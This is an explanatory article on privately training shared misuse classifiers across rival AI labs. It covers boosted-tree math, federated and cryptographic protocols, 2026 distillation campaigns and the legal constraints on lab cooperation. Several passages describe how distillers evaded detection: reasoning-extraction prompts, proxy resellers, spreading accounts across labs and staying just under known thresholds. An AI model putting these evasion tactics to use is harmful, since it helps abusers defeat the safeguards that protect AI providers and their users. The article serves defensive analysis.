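# Training shared misuse classifiers across rival AI developers: secure tree-learning protocols and what they leak

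## How decision trees are trained on data from several owners

A misuse classifier scores requests, conversations or accounts for likely abuse of an AI service, such as using a chatbot to write malware or run a fraud. The companies that build large AI models, often called labs, can train these classifiers on their own logs. But each lab sees only the abuse on its own service, and a person banned by one lab can open an account with another. Combining the logs of several labs would provide more examples of abuse, and more kinds of it. Labs have good reason not to share their logs, though, because the logs contain customers' private conversations and would show competitors how many customers a lab has and what those customers do.

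For more than two decades, cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have designed protocols that let several owners of private data train one model together, and have tested them on medical, financial and public benchmark data. No AI lab has announced that it trains a misuse classifier this way, so we can only infer how well the protocols would work for labs from results on other data.

A large part of this research concerns decision trees, which suit the task because much of what a lab knows about an account fits in a table: requests per minute, age of the account, share of requests the model refused. *SoK* (Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 103 papers on training trees jointly and privately, ranks trees among the strongest methods for such tables and adds that a person can follow how a tree reaches its result. The best-known software for training trees is XGBoost.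 *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that presented it, reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used the software.

### From one tree to boosted trees

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests. Each test sits at a node and compares one feature with a threshold, for example "more than 30 requests per minute". An account starts at the top node, moves left or right according to each result, and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Training means choosing the tests and leaf numbers to fit records whose labels are already known. For a misuse classifier, the label y is 1 for an account that reviewers found abusive and 0 for any other.

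A single small tree is a crude classifier, so boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An account's score s is the sum of the numbers at the leaves it reaches, one in each tree. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns this score into a probability of abuse. If every score starts at 0, every account starts at p = 0.5.

To correct errors, the algorithm has to measure them. The usual measure for a two-way decision is the logistic loss, which equals −ln p for an abusive account and −ln(1 − p) for an innocent one. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. XGBoost replaces this curve, near the current score, with a parabola, and to draw the parabola it needs only the curve's slope and its curvature:

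g = p − y

h = p(1 − p)

The slope g is called the gradient, and the curvature h is called the Hessian. A demonstration script for XGBoost, *custom objective*, calculates both this way. At p = 0.5, an innocent account has g = 0.5, an abusive one has g = −0.5, and both have h = 0.25. Once the model scores an abusive account at 0.95, the account's g is −0.05 and its h is about 0.05, so the account hardly affects the next tree.

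Now take all the accounts that land in one leaf, and write G for the sum of their gradients and H for the sum of their Hessians. If the leaf holds the number w, it changes the total loss by about Gw + ½(H + λ)w², as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives. The constant λ is a penalty on large leaf numbers, and it weighs most on leaves with few accounts. The expression is smallest at

w = −G / (H + λ)

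and at that point the loss has fallen by ½ G²/(H + λ). Splitting a leaf in two is worthwhile if the two new leaves together lower the loss by more than the undivided leaf could. The difference is the gain of the split, with L and R for the left and right side:

gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

Here γ is a fixed penalty for the extra leaf, which XGBoost sets to 0 by default. The four sums G_L, H_L, G_R and H_R, called the split statistics, are the only values in the formula that come from the data.

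### One split on a thousand accounts

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, have 1,000 accounts between them, all listed for now in one table. Of these accounts, 900 are slow, meaning they send at most 30 requests per minute, and 20 of the slow accounts are abusive. The other 100 are fast, and 80 of them are abusive. Every account starts at p = 0.5, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.

On the slow side, 880 innocent accounts contribute 0.5 each and 20 abusive accounts contribute −0.5 each, so G_L = 440 − 10 = 430, and H_L = 900 × 0.25 = 225. On the fast side G_R = 10 − 40 = −30 and H_R = 25. The formula gives

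gain = ½ [ 430²/226 + (−30)²/26 − 400²/251 ] = ½ [ 818.14 + 34.62 − 637.45 ] ≈ 107.7

That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A test unrelated to abuse, such as whether an account number is odd or even, might put 500 accounts, 50 of them abusive, on each side. Each side then has G = 200 and H = 125, and the gain is about −1.3. The gain is negative even with γ = 0 because the penalty λ now applies to two leaves instead of one.

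The leaf numbers for the split on speed are −430/226 ≈ −1.90 for slow accounts and 30/26 ≈ 1.15 for fast ones. The logistic function converts these to probabilities of 13 and 76 percent, while the true shares of abusive accounts are 2.2 and 80 percent. The first tree's corrections are in the right direction but too small. If a second tree splits on speed again, with g and h recalculated from the new probabilities, its leaf numbers are about −0.94 and 0.21. Adding them to the first tree's numbers gives probabilities of 5.5 and 80 percent. In practice, XGBoost multiplies each new tree's leaf numbers by a shrinkage factor, 0.3 by default, so the predictions improve in more, smaller steps and later trees have room to use other features.

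Real training has to search every feature and every possible threshold for the best split. Chen and Guestrin describe an exact method and an approximate one. The exact method sorts the accounts by each feature and updates the sums of g and h account by account. The approximate method, for data too large for one machine to hold, divides each feature into bins at chosen percentiles and adds up g and h within each bin. Running totals across the resulting histogram give the gain from splitting at each bin boundary.

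### Why sums are enough

The gain formula uses only sums over accounts, and a sum over 1,000 accounts is the same whether one organisation computes it or three organisations combine their subtotals. In this example, the three labs keep their own records, divided as follows.

| Lab | Slow accounts (abusive) | G | H | Fast accounts (abusive) | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 (10) | 240 | 125 | 50 (42) | −17 | 12.5 |
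| B | 300 (6) | 144 | 75 | 46 (36) | −13 | 11.5 |
| C | 100 (4) | 46 | 25 | 4 (2) | 0 | 1 |
| Together | 900 (20) | 430 | 225 | 100 (80) | −30 | 25 |

Each lab works out four numbers from its own accounts. The column totals equal the sums from the pooled table, so the gain is again about 107.7 and the leaf numbers are the same. The labs must add their sums before calculating the gain, because the formula squares the sums and so the labs' separate gains would not add up to the pooled gain.

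Lab C benefits most from joint training. Two of its four fast accounts are abusive, so on its own data the split has a gain of about 1.5, the leaf for fast accounts gets the value 0, and those accounts score 50 percent. With the joint sums, they score 76 percent, based almost entirely on evidence from the other two labs.

The labs grow a whole tree by repeating this exchange. Each lab sends a coordinator its histogram for the current node. The coordinator adds the histograms, picks the split with the highest gain and announces it. Each lab then sends its own accounts left or right and prepares histograms for the two new nodes. When the tree is complete, each lab updates the probabilities of its own accounts and the next tree begins. This is a form of federated learning, in which data owners exchange model updates or statistics without sharing the data itself. In *TimberStrike*, Di Gennaro,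 De Lucia and colleagues (2025) describe a very similar procedure in NVFlare, Nvidia's software for federated training, except that the server returns the summed histograms and each participant finds the best split from them. They note that adding histograms has the same effect as giving each node more records.

The messages are small, and their size doesn't depend on how many accounts a lab has. With 50 features, 32 bins per feature and two numbers per bin, a lab sends 3,200 numbers per node. The labs must agree on the bin boundaries beforehand, and sensible boundaries depend on the distribution of their combined data. Chen and Guestrin designed a summary of each feature's distribution that several machines can compute separately and then merge. Rival labs that used it would have to send one more message about their customers.

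So no raw record has to move, but the sums still reveal information about the records. For example, if the starting probability is known to be 0.5, anyone who sees a lab's H can divide it by 0.25 to get the number of accounts. Rivals also have little experience of training models together. *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists working systems such as Google's keyboard but gives few examples of separate organisations training together.

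### Who holds which part of the table

In the example, each lab holds different accounts but describes them by the same features. This is called horizontal data because a horizontal line through the joint table separates one lab's rows from the next lab's. NIST's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* illustrates it with banks that each hold complete transaction records for their own customers.

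With vertical data, the owners hold different columns about the same people. Suppose the same 1,000 people use lab A's chatbot, lab B's coding assistant and lab C's image generator. Lab A has chat statistics and its reviewers' labels. Lab B records how often each person's code scans other people's networks, and lab C records how many of each person's images its filters blocked. Lab A is called the active party because it holds the labels, and labs B and C are called passive parties because they hold only features.

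Training is harder here because testing a split on lab B's feature requires adding up lab A's gradients over the people on each side of the split, and neither lab can do that alone. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing methods by the direction in which information travels. In some, the passive parties send the active party the order in which their features rank the records. In others, the active party sends out the gradients and Hessians, which need protection because at p = 0.5 a gradient of −0.5 reveals that the record is labelled abusive. Either way, the parties must first establish which people they have in common, and they must also track each node's instance space, which is the list of identifiers for the records that reach it.

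Real labs would probably face a mixture, with most actors holding accounts at only one lab and some at several. This is a guess about their customers, but NIST describes a mixture elsewhere, in which a payment network held transactions and several banks held account details.

### Computing on numbers that nobody may see

If the sums are sensitive, the labs can try to add them without revealing them to one another. The simplest tool is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Say lab A wants to split its number of abusive fast accounts, 42, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Lab A picks two pieces at random, 71 and 15, and then sets the third to 56 so that the total is 142, which counts as 42. It keeps one piece and gives one each to labs B and C. Any two pieces are consistent with every secret from 0 to 99.

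Lab B shares its own number, 36, as 28, 83 and 25. Each lab adds the two pieces it holds: 71 + 28 = 99, 15 + 83 = 98 and 56 + 25 = 81. Those three results add up to 278, which counts as 78, the sum of 42 and 36. The labs have added the two numbers without any lab receiving another's number.

Secure aggregation applies this to a whole list of numbers from every participant and reveals only the total. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes the version just described, in which participants exchange pieces, add up what they hold and send the results to an aggregator. Secure aggregation hides less when the group is small. In a group of three, lab A can subtract its own contribution from the total and learn the sum for B and C. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out C's exactly. A consortium of a few labs has this problem, unlike a phone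 keyboard with millions of users.

Homomorphic encryption can achieve the same result. It allows anyone to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and some schemes also allow multiplication. The labs could encrypt 240, 144 and 46 under a common public key, and a coordinator could combine the three ciphertexts into an encryption of 430. But whoever holds the decryption key to read the total could also decrypt the separate contributions. NIST mentions two ways to prevent this: the key can be held by a separate party who never colludes with the coordinator, or split among the participants so that they can decrypt only together.

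Secure multiparty computation, or MPC, is the general case: a family of protocols by which parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only the output on which they agreed. Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, use it to train a small neural network on hospital data. The hospitals split every value into two shares and send one to each of two servers, which do the work with assistance from a third machine. Additions cost no communication, as in the example above. Multiplications do. To multiply two shared numbers x and y, the helper first hands out shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product ab. The servers reveal x − a and y − b, which look random to them, and then build shares of the product from the identity

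xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

in which every term is either public, already shared, or a public number times a shared one. The gain formula needs squares and divisions, and picking the best split needs comparisons as well, all of which take many such exchanges. Adding histograms in secret is cheap, then, and choosing a split in secret is expensive, which tempts designers to reveal the sums and do the rest in the open.

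A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data with hardware instead of mathematics. It is an isolated area of a processor that works on data the machine's owner cannot read, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The labs could inspect a training program, check that the environment runs only that program, and send it their encrypted records. Chatel and colleagues report that XGBoost in such an environment took 4.5 to 5.1 times as much computation as the ordinary version. The labs would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the isolation is imperfect. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who control the server and learn about the data from running times and memory access patterns, or who reset the environment to an earlier state and make it repeat a calculation.

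Differential privacy, or DP, concerns the result and leaves the calculation alone. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

with δ close to zero. In words: whether or not one particular account was in the data, every result is almost equally likely. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. The procedure achieves this by adding random noise, for instance to the sums from which it calculates the leaf numbers. The promise covers one record at a time. It does much less to hide facts about a lab as a whole, such as the share of its customers who are abusive, and those may be what a rival most wants to know.

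A DP guarantee on a model's output also doesn't prevent leaks through side effects of the calculation, such as its running time. Kirschte and colleagues trained 500 models at ε = 0.1 on three records each, repeated this on datasets that differed by one record, and tried to tell the two cases apart from the running time alone. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, they detected the difference 29 percent of the time, whereas the DP bound on the model's output would have allowed a detection rate of little more than 0.2 percent. Three records and 30,000 trees per model are extreme conditions, and the effect would be much harder to measure on a large dataset.

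These guarantees all depend on assumptions about how the participants behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol, for example by sending false sums or crafted messages. Most of the cryptographic schemes that Chatel and colleagues surveyed assume semi-honest parties, and only a handful of those also consider parties that pool what they have seen. Magara and colleagues assume that their three computing parties do not collude. Labs that have signed a contract and expect audits might be semi-honest, and their rivalry gives them a motive to study what they receive.

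### Three places where information escapes

The messages the parties exchange during training are the most obvious leak. In horizontal training of trees, these messages are histograms, chosen splits and leaf numbers. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from a British government centre that worked with NIST, reviews attacks that rebuilt training images almost perfectly from the messages exchanged in training neural networks. Protecting these messages is called input privacy, which secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption, MPC and TEEs are meant to provide.

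The finished model can leak information even if the labs trained it without revealing a single sum. Each lab may receive a copy whose thresholds and leaf numbers depend on everyone's accounts. Magara and colleagues state that MPC does not cover leakage from the released output. Limiting that leakage is the goal of output privacy, and CDEI calls differential privacy the most comprehensive approach to it. NIST concludes that a complete system has to protect both the inputs and the output.

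The labs might also decide that nobody gets a copy of the model. They could keep it encrypted or split into shares, and each lab would submit an account and receive only a score. Only the scores would then leak information. In the example, lab A could submit an invented account, raise its speed by one request per minute at a time, and find the threshold where the score jumps from 13 to 76 percent. With real models, an attacker can also use the scores to judge whether a particular record was in the training data. DP helps here too, because the same bound covers anything computed from a differentially private model, including its scores. Without DP's noise, the labs can only limit who can query the model and how often.

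Chatel and colleagues surveyed how published schemes handle the first of these leaks, the messages. They found that efficient solutions exist, "but often at the cost of some information leakage", while the few schemes that protect training from end to end do not suit every situation. Most of the papers keep the raw records confidential but exchange other information in the clear, such as counts, gains, the chosen split or the name of the party that owns it. Chatel and colleagues list ten works that avoid leaking such intermediate values and eight that keep the final model secret. They attribute the scarcity to overhead, since a scheme without any leakage has to do its comparisons and divisions under encryption or on secret shares.

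In 2021, it was an open question whether a leaked gain or histogram does any harm. Chatel and colleagues knew of no concrete attack that exploited such statistics in tree training. They warned designers mainly by analogy with genomics, smart meters and location data, where researchers had inferred facts about individuals from aggregates. Di Gennaro and colleagues have since developed an attack that exploits these statistics in tree training.

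## What rival AI developers share about misuse today

Labs already share some information about misuse, though far less than joint training would require. The best-documented case concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers of another. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can also distil a lab's model without permission by sending it huge numbers of prompts and keeping the replies. In February 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described such campaigns against their services.

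### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

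These totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but even over a single month, the average account would have sent about 22 prompts a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have sent thousands of prompts through a typical one, but volume per account would have been a poor warning sign for most of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through evidence that tied accounts to one another or to a particular lab, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

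Google's disclosure came earlier, on February 12. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make the Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. Google recognised the attack in real time. It had also seen similar attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. It did not say how many accounts were involved.

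On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers. Bloomberg's report includes no account totals from OpenAI either, so the three disclosures can't be added up or compared in size.

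All three companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, but three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since made it too. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the attribution because the underlying logs remain private. But a joint classifier depends less on who ran the campaigns than on what each company could observe of them on its own service.

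### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Threats include likely attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators, which are traces such as an IP address that an attacker has used. Capabilities of concern include the ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

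A year later, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating how models respond to biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. Those datasets are the closest the Forum comes to shared training data. None of its announcements mentions exchanging user logs, account records or labelled lists of abusive accounts, so the labs mostly share indicators and techniques.

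The agreement might still allow a shared misuse classifier. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse. But the information has to fall into one of the agreement's categories, which the Forum says it designed for the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI. Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits because it is a form of unauthorised access, but using a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam probably doesn't. This is an interpretation of the Forum's wording, and the Forum hasn't said how it would treat a jointly trained model.

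According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The think tank FDD (2026) dated the announcement to April 6 and called it a strong first step that would need more explicit government oversight to go further. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities.

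The new exchange seems to have stayed cautious. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when they only discussed ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet discussed countermeasures (quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*). A joint classifier would be a way to spot distillation, a topic members have at least begun to discuss, but building one together goes well beyond discussion.

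### How a campaign hides between labs

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the Chinese companies spread their operations over several providers, platforms and access routes to avoid detection at any single point. The companies also used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

Splitting a campaign across labs can keep each part too small to prompt an investigation. Suppose each lab investigates whenever 100 accounts use variations of the same prompt. A distiller with 240 accounts at one lab would be investigated. With 80 accounts at each of three labs, it would not be, although the labs together hold all the evidence.

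Joint training on horizontal data would help with only part of this problem. Suppose a reseller has 3,000 accounts and 1,000 payment cards, and each lab's table has a column for the number of other accounts on the same card. If the reseller opens all the accounts at one lab, three to a card, the value is 2 for every account, which is suspicious. But if it splits them across three labs and uses each card once at each lab, the value is always 0. Adding the labs' histograms doesn't recover the link, because each lab would put its 1,000 accounts in the bin for 0. The labs would need a matching protocol to find the cards they have in common.

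Horizontal training does help when each account already looks unusual but a lab has too few examples to learn from. For example, resellers' accounts might tend to run at full speed from the day they open. A lab that has caught only four such accounts can't tell whether the pattern is real, just as lab C in the earlier example learned almost nothing from its four fast accounts. If the lab could add the other labs' counts to its own, it could recognise the next such account.

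Labs don't hold all the evidence of misuse. The agencies describe third-party aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and automatically obscure users' metadata. A lab may see an aggregator as one very large customer and know nothing about its individual users. The aggregator has their sign-up dates and payment details, while the lab has the text of their prompts. Combining the two would be a vertical problem and would require the aggregator's cooperation.

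A single lab can still detect some campaigns on its own. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The disclosures can't show how much a joint detector would add, because a lab can disclose only what it has caught. No lab has published an estimate of what it missed, or a comparison between a detector trained on its own data and one that also uses other labs' indicators.

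Sharing indicators is the obvious alternative to joint training. Indicators are easy to exchange and to explain to a lawyer, but they expire quickly. A blocklist of 20,000 accounts does little good once the proxy service has opened new ones. A classifier trained on how such accounts behave can be applied to accounts that were not in its training data, for as long as the behaviour lasts.

### What fits in a table

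Labs use several kinds of detector together. Google says it uses what it learns from disabled accounts to strengthen both its classifiers and Gemini. Anthropic has classifiers that detect distillation patterns, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. It also uses "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for finding coordinated accounts. Neither company describes the design of these systems in detail.

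Classifiers that read prompts or conversations are almost always neural networks today. Distinguishing a question about how a poison works from a request for help using it requires wording and context that no short list of numbers can capture. Decision trees take short lists of numbers as input, so they are well suited to combining facts about an account but not to reading text.

Much of the evidence for distillation is about accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt would be unremarkable if one customer sent it once, but it suggests an attack when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The signals that labs and agencies mention would convert fairly easily to columns in a training dataset. The labs don't publish their features,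 so the conversions in the middle of this table are suggestions.

| Signal | Possible column | Mentioned by |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of a subscription | Usage divided by the typical usage for that plan | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| New account at full speed | Hours from sign-up to the first usage limit | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Shared payment method | Number of other accounts that pay the same way | Anthropic |
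| Synchronised traffic | Similarity to the hourly traffic of the closest other account | Anthropic |
| Repetitive prompts | Largest share of prompts built on one template | Anthropic |
| Attempts to extract reasoning | Average score from a text classifier | Anthropic |

The last row connects the two kinds of detector. Each lab can run a neural network over its own conversations, keep the text in-house and enter only the score in the table. But a score of 0.8 from one lab's classifier may mean what 0.5 means at another, and a tree would apply the same threshold to both. To make scores comparable, the labs could run the same text classifier, replace each score with its percentile within that lab, or calibrate their classifiers on a common set of prompts, such as the Forum's evaluation datasets. Percentiles would hide the difference between a lab with a lot of abuse and one with little. Other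 columns also need to be made comparable, because labs sell different plans and count usage in different units.

A joint tree model could therefore cover abuse that shows up as a pattern across many requests or accounts. Besides distillation, that might include unauthorised resale, bulk registration with stolen cards, and automated spam or fraud. These examples are guesses based on the kinds of signals available, and no lab has announced such a model. The model could do little about a person who opens an ordinary account, asks a few dangerous questions about a pathogen and leaves, because the only evidence is in the text. The same is true of a new jailbreak, so the Forum's present method of sending other labs the jailbreak itself probably works better for those.

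Innocent accounts can also resemble abusive ones. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum notes that each common distillation method has harmless uses. For instance, developers often ask a strong model to grade a weaker one's answers and explain the grade, which is also a way to extract the strong model's reasoning. eSecurity Planet adds that large business customers produce some of the same traffic signals as distillers. More labs would contribute more of these innocent cases, and training a classifier requires them at least as much as examples of abuse.

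### What a lab would want to hide

Tree training can leave out what users wrote, which is the most sensitive item in a lab's logs, provided the columns hold only counts and scores. Customers' identities are harder to protect. A rival can still identify the company behind an unnamed row if the row shows far more traffic than any other customer could produce, or if the rival already knows roughly how much that company uses.

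A lab would also want to hide how many customers it has and how many of them are abusive, but the split statistics would reveal both. At the start of training, H is a quarter of the number of accounts, and the number of abusive accounts is half the total minus G. In the earlier example, lab B's sums over all its accounts are H = 86.5 and G = 131. A rival could use them to work out that B has 346 accounts, of which 173 − 131 = 42 are abusive, or about 12 percent. A lab with a high rate may have careless sign-up checks or may simply be better at catching abuse, but a competitor's sales staff could present the rate as evidence of careless checks.

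Detection thresholds are secrets worth more to abusers than to rivals. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers test the quality of the answers they receive to notice when a provider has begun to defend itself. A distiller who knew that a classifier reacts above 30 requests per minute could send 29. A finished decision tree contains its thresholds in readable form. Under joint training, several companies would hold the same tree, so a leak at any one of them would reveal the thresholds they all use.

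### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging sensitive business information can help to prove such an agreement or be unlawful in itself. Cybersecurity companies worried that sharing information about cyber threats could break this law. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) declared that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind, and the next year Congress passed a law that explicitly protected it. Just Security argues that the 2015 law doesn't cover the new AI risks. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024, and by August 2026 they had issued no guidelines for AI security.

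The Just Security article calls on Congress to fill the gap. Its writers developed a proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, so they are advocates as well as analysts. The article's main argument is that legal caution delays warnings between labs. Researchers who discover an attack need to contact other labs quickly, but a company lawyer can't approve the contact without studying the facts, and an official agency opinion often takes months. Agency guidance would help, the article says, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

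Their opponents have mostly attacked the labs' separate request for permission to slow down AI development together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Miller, a lawyer in private practice, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave the labs more room for safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

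The subscriber lawsuit of September 2026 is also about slowing down. AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A misuse classifier wouldn't delay anyone's products, so the suit is little help in judging whether one would be legal. It does support the point about private plaintiffs, since these users sued over public statements.

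The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most resisted a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh a safety benefit against harm to competition. The experts were not asked about a joint classifier, but they might have been more relaxed about one, because sharing threat information raises fewer of these objections than delaying a product does.

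Just Security supports the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. One senator and one representative from each party introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on it. It would give companies an affirmative defence, meaning they could still be sued but would win if they proved they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The listed risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, and help with biological or offensive cyber weapons. Companies would also need internal controls to prevent other uses of what they received. According to the summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, companies would have to give the Department of Justice written notice before any coordinated action,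 whereas Just Security mentions advance notice only for coordinated delays.

A classifier built solely to detect Chinese distillation would have a fair chance of qualifying for the defence, which applies only when a listed risk is the exclusive purpose. A general misuse classifier that also caught spammers and card thieves probably wouldn't qualify, because spam and card theft aren't listed risks. This could lead labs to build a narrower model than they otherwise would, with less training data.

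Neither the bill's sponsors nor the Chamber's experts discuss whether it matters that labs would exchange a model but keep their data to themselves. It ought to matter somewhat, because one concern about information exchange is that rivals who know each other's customers and volumes may compete less. A protocol that hides this information would remove much of that concern. It would also help the labs show that they had shared no more than they needed.

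Training the classifier securely wouldn't change the law on what the labs do with the result. If they agreed to refuse anyone whom the shared model scored above 90 percent, they would still be deciding together whom to serve. In distillation cases, some of the people they refused would be competitors. Senator Adam Schiff's office lists boycotts among the practices that would remain illegal under the bill. The labs would face less legal risk if each chose its own threshold and decided what to do about an account. They would also have to convince an investigator that they had trained only a misuse classifier, which is harder when the messages between them look like random numbers. An audited copy of the program and a record of each run might be enough.

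Somebody would have to run all this. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting organisation, which could work within existing law. The Forum is a more obvious host, since it already has legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange and plans to "develop, host and distribute" safety tools. Its weakness is that its members include no startups and not SpaceX's AI division, whose Grok models are among the listed targets. The Forum intends to try sharing with other developers. The government might also bring companies together. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a proposal to have NIST write guidance and to convene the industry on cyber defence. Neither proposal includes a plan for joint training.

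### Privacy law

Privacy law receives less attention in this debate, but it distinguishes more sharply between sharing data and sharing a model. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars providers of communication and remote computing services from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, although they may do so where necessary to protect their own rights or property. It is unclear how far the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot, and a lab that disclosed logs to protect a competitor's property would be stretching the exception. The Act is much more permissive about sharing non-content records with private companies. Sharing a table of counts is therefore easier to defend than sharing conversations, even without cryptography.

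European law is stricter about the table of account records. The General Data Protection Regulation covers even a record without a name if someone could reasonably link it to a person. A lab needs a legal basis for using such records. A legitimate interest can provide one, and the regulation's preamble recognises fraud prevention as such an interest. The lab must also use only the data it needs, and a protocol that keeps its records in-house helps it show that it does. The regulation still applies under such a protocol, because training on its own customers' records counts as processing them. If the classifier closed accounts without human review, the rules on automated decisions could apply as well.

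The model itself may also count as personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Whether labs can avoid data protection rules by exchanging trees and sums therefore depends partly on how much of a customer's record an attacker can reconstruct from them.

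## Federated XGBoost and the TimberStrike reconstruction attack

For horizontal data, researchers have measured how much of a record an attacker can reconstruct. The amount depends on what the training software sends to each participant. Some federated XGBoost packages pass whole trees between participants, while others pass histograms. In 2025, Di Gennaro and colleagues attacked five such systems with TimberStrike, a method in which one participant uses the messages it receives to rebuild the others' training data. They tested it on medical records, so we can only infer how well it would work on labs' account tables.

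### Who sends trees and who sends histograms

*Quickstart XGBoost*, a guide to the free federated learning framework Flower, describes two ways to train boosted trees. In bagging, every participant downloads the joint model, trains one more tree on its own records and sends that tree to the server. The server adds all the new trees to the joint model and returns it to everyone. In cyclic training, participants take turns adding a tree, and the server passes the whole model from one to the next. Both methods train each tree on one participant's records, so participants help one another only because each new tree corrects errors left by other participants' trees.

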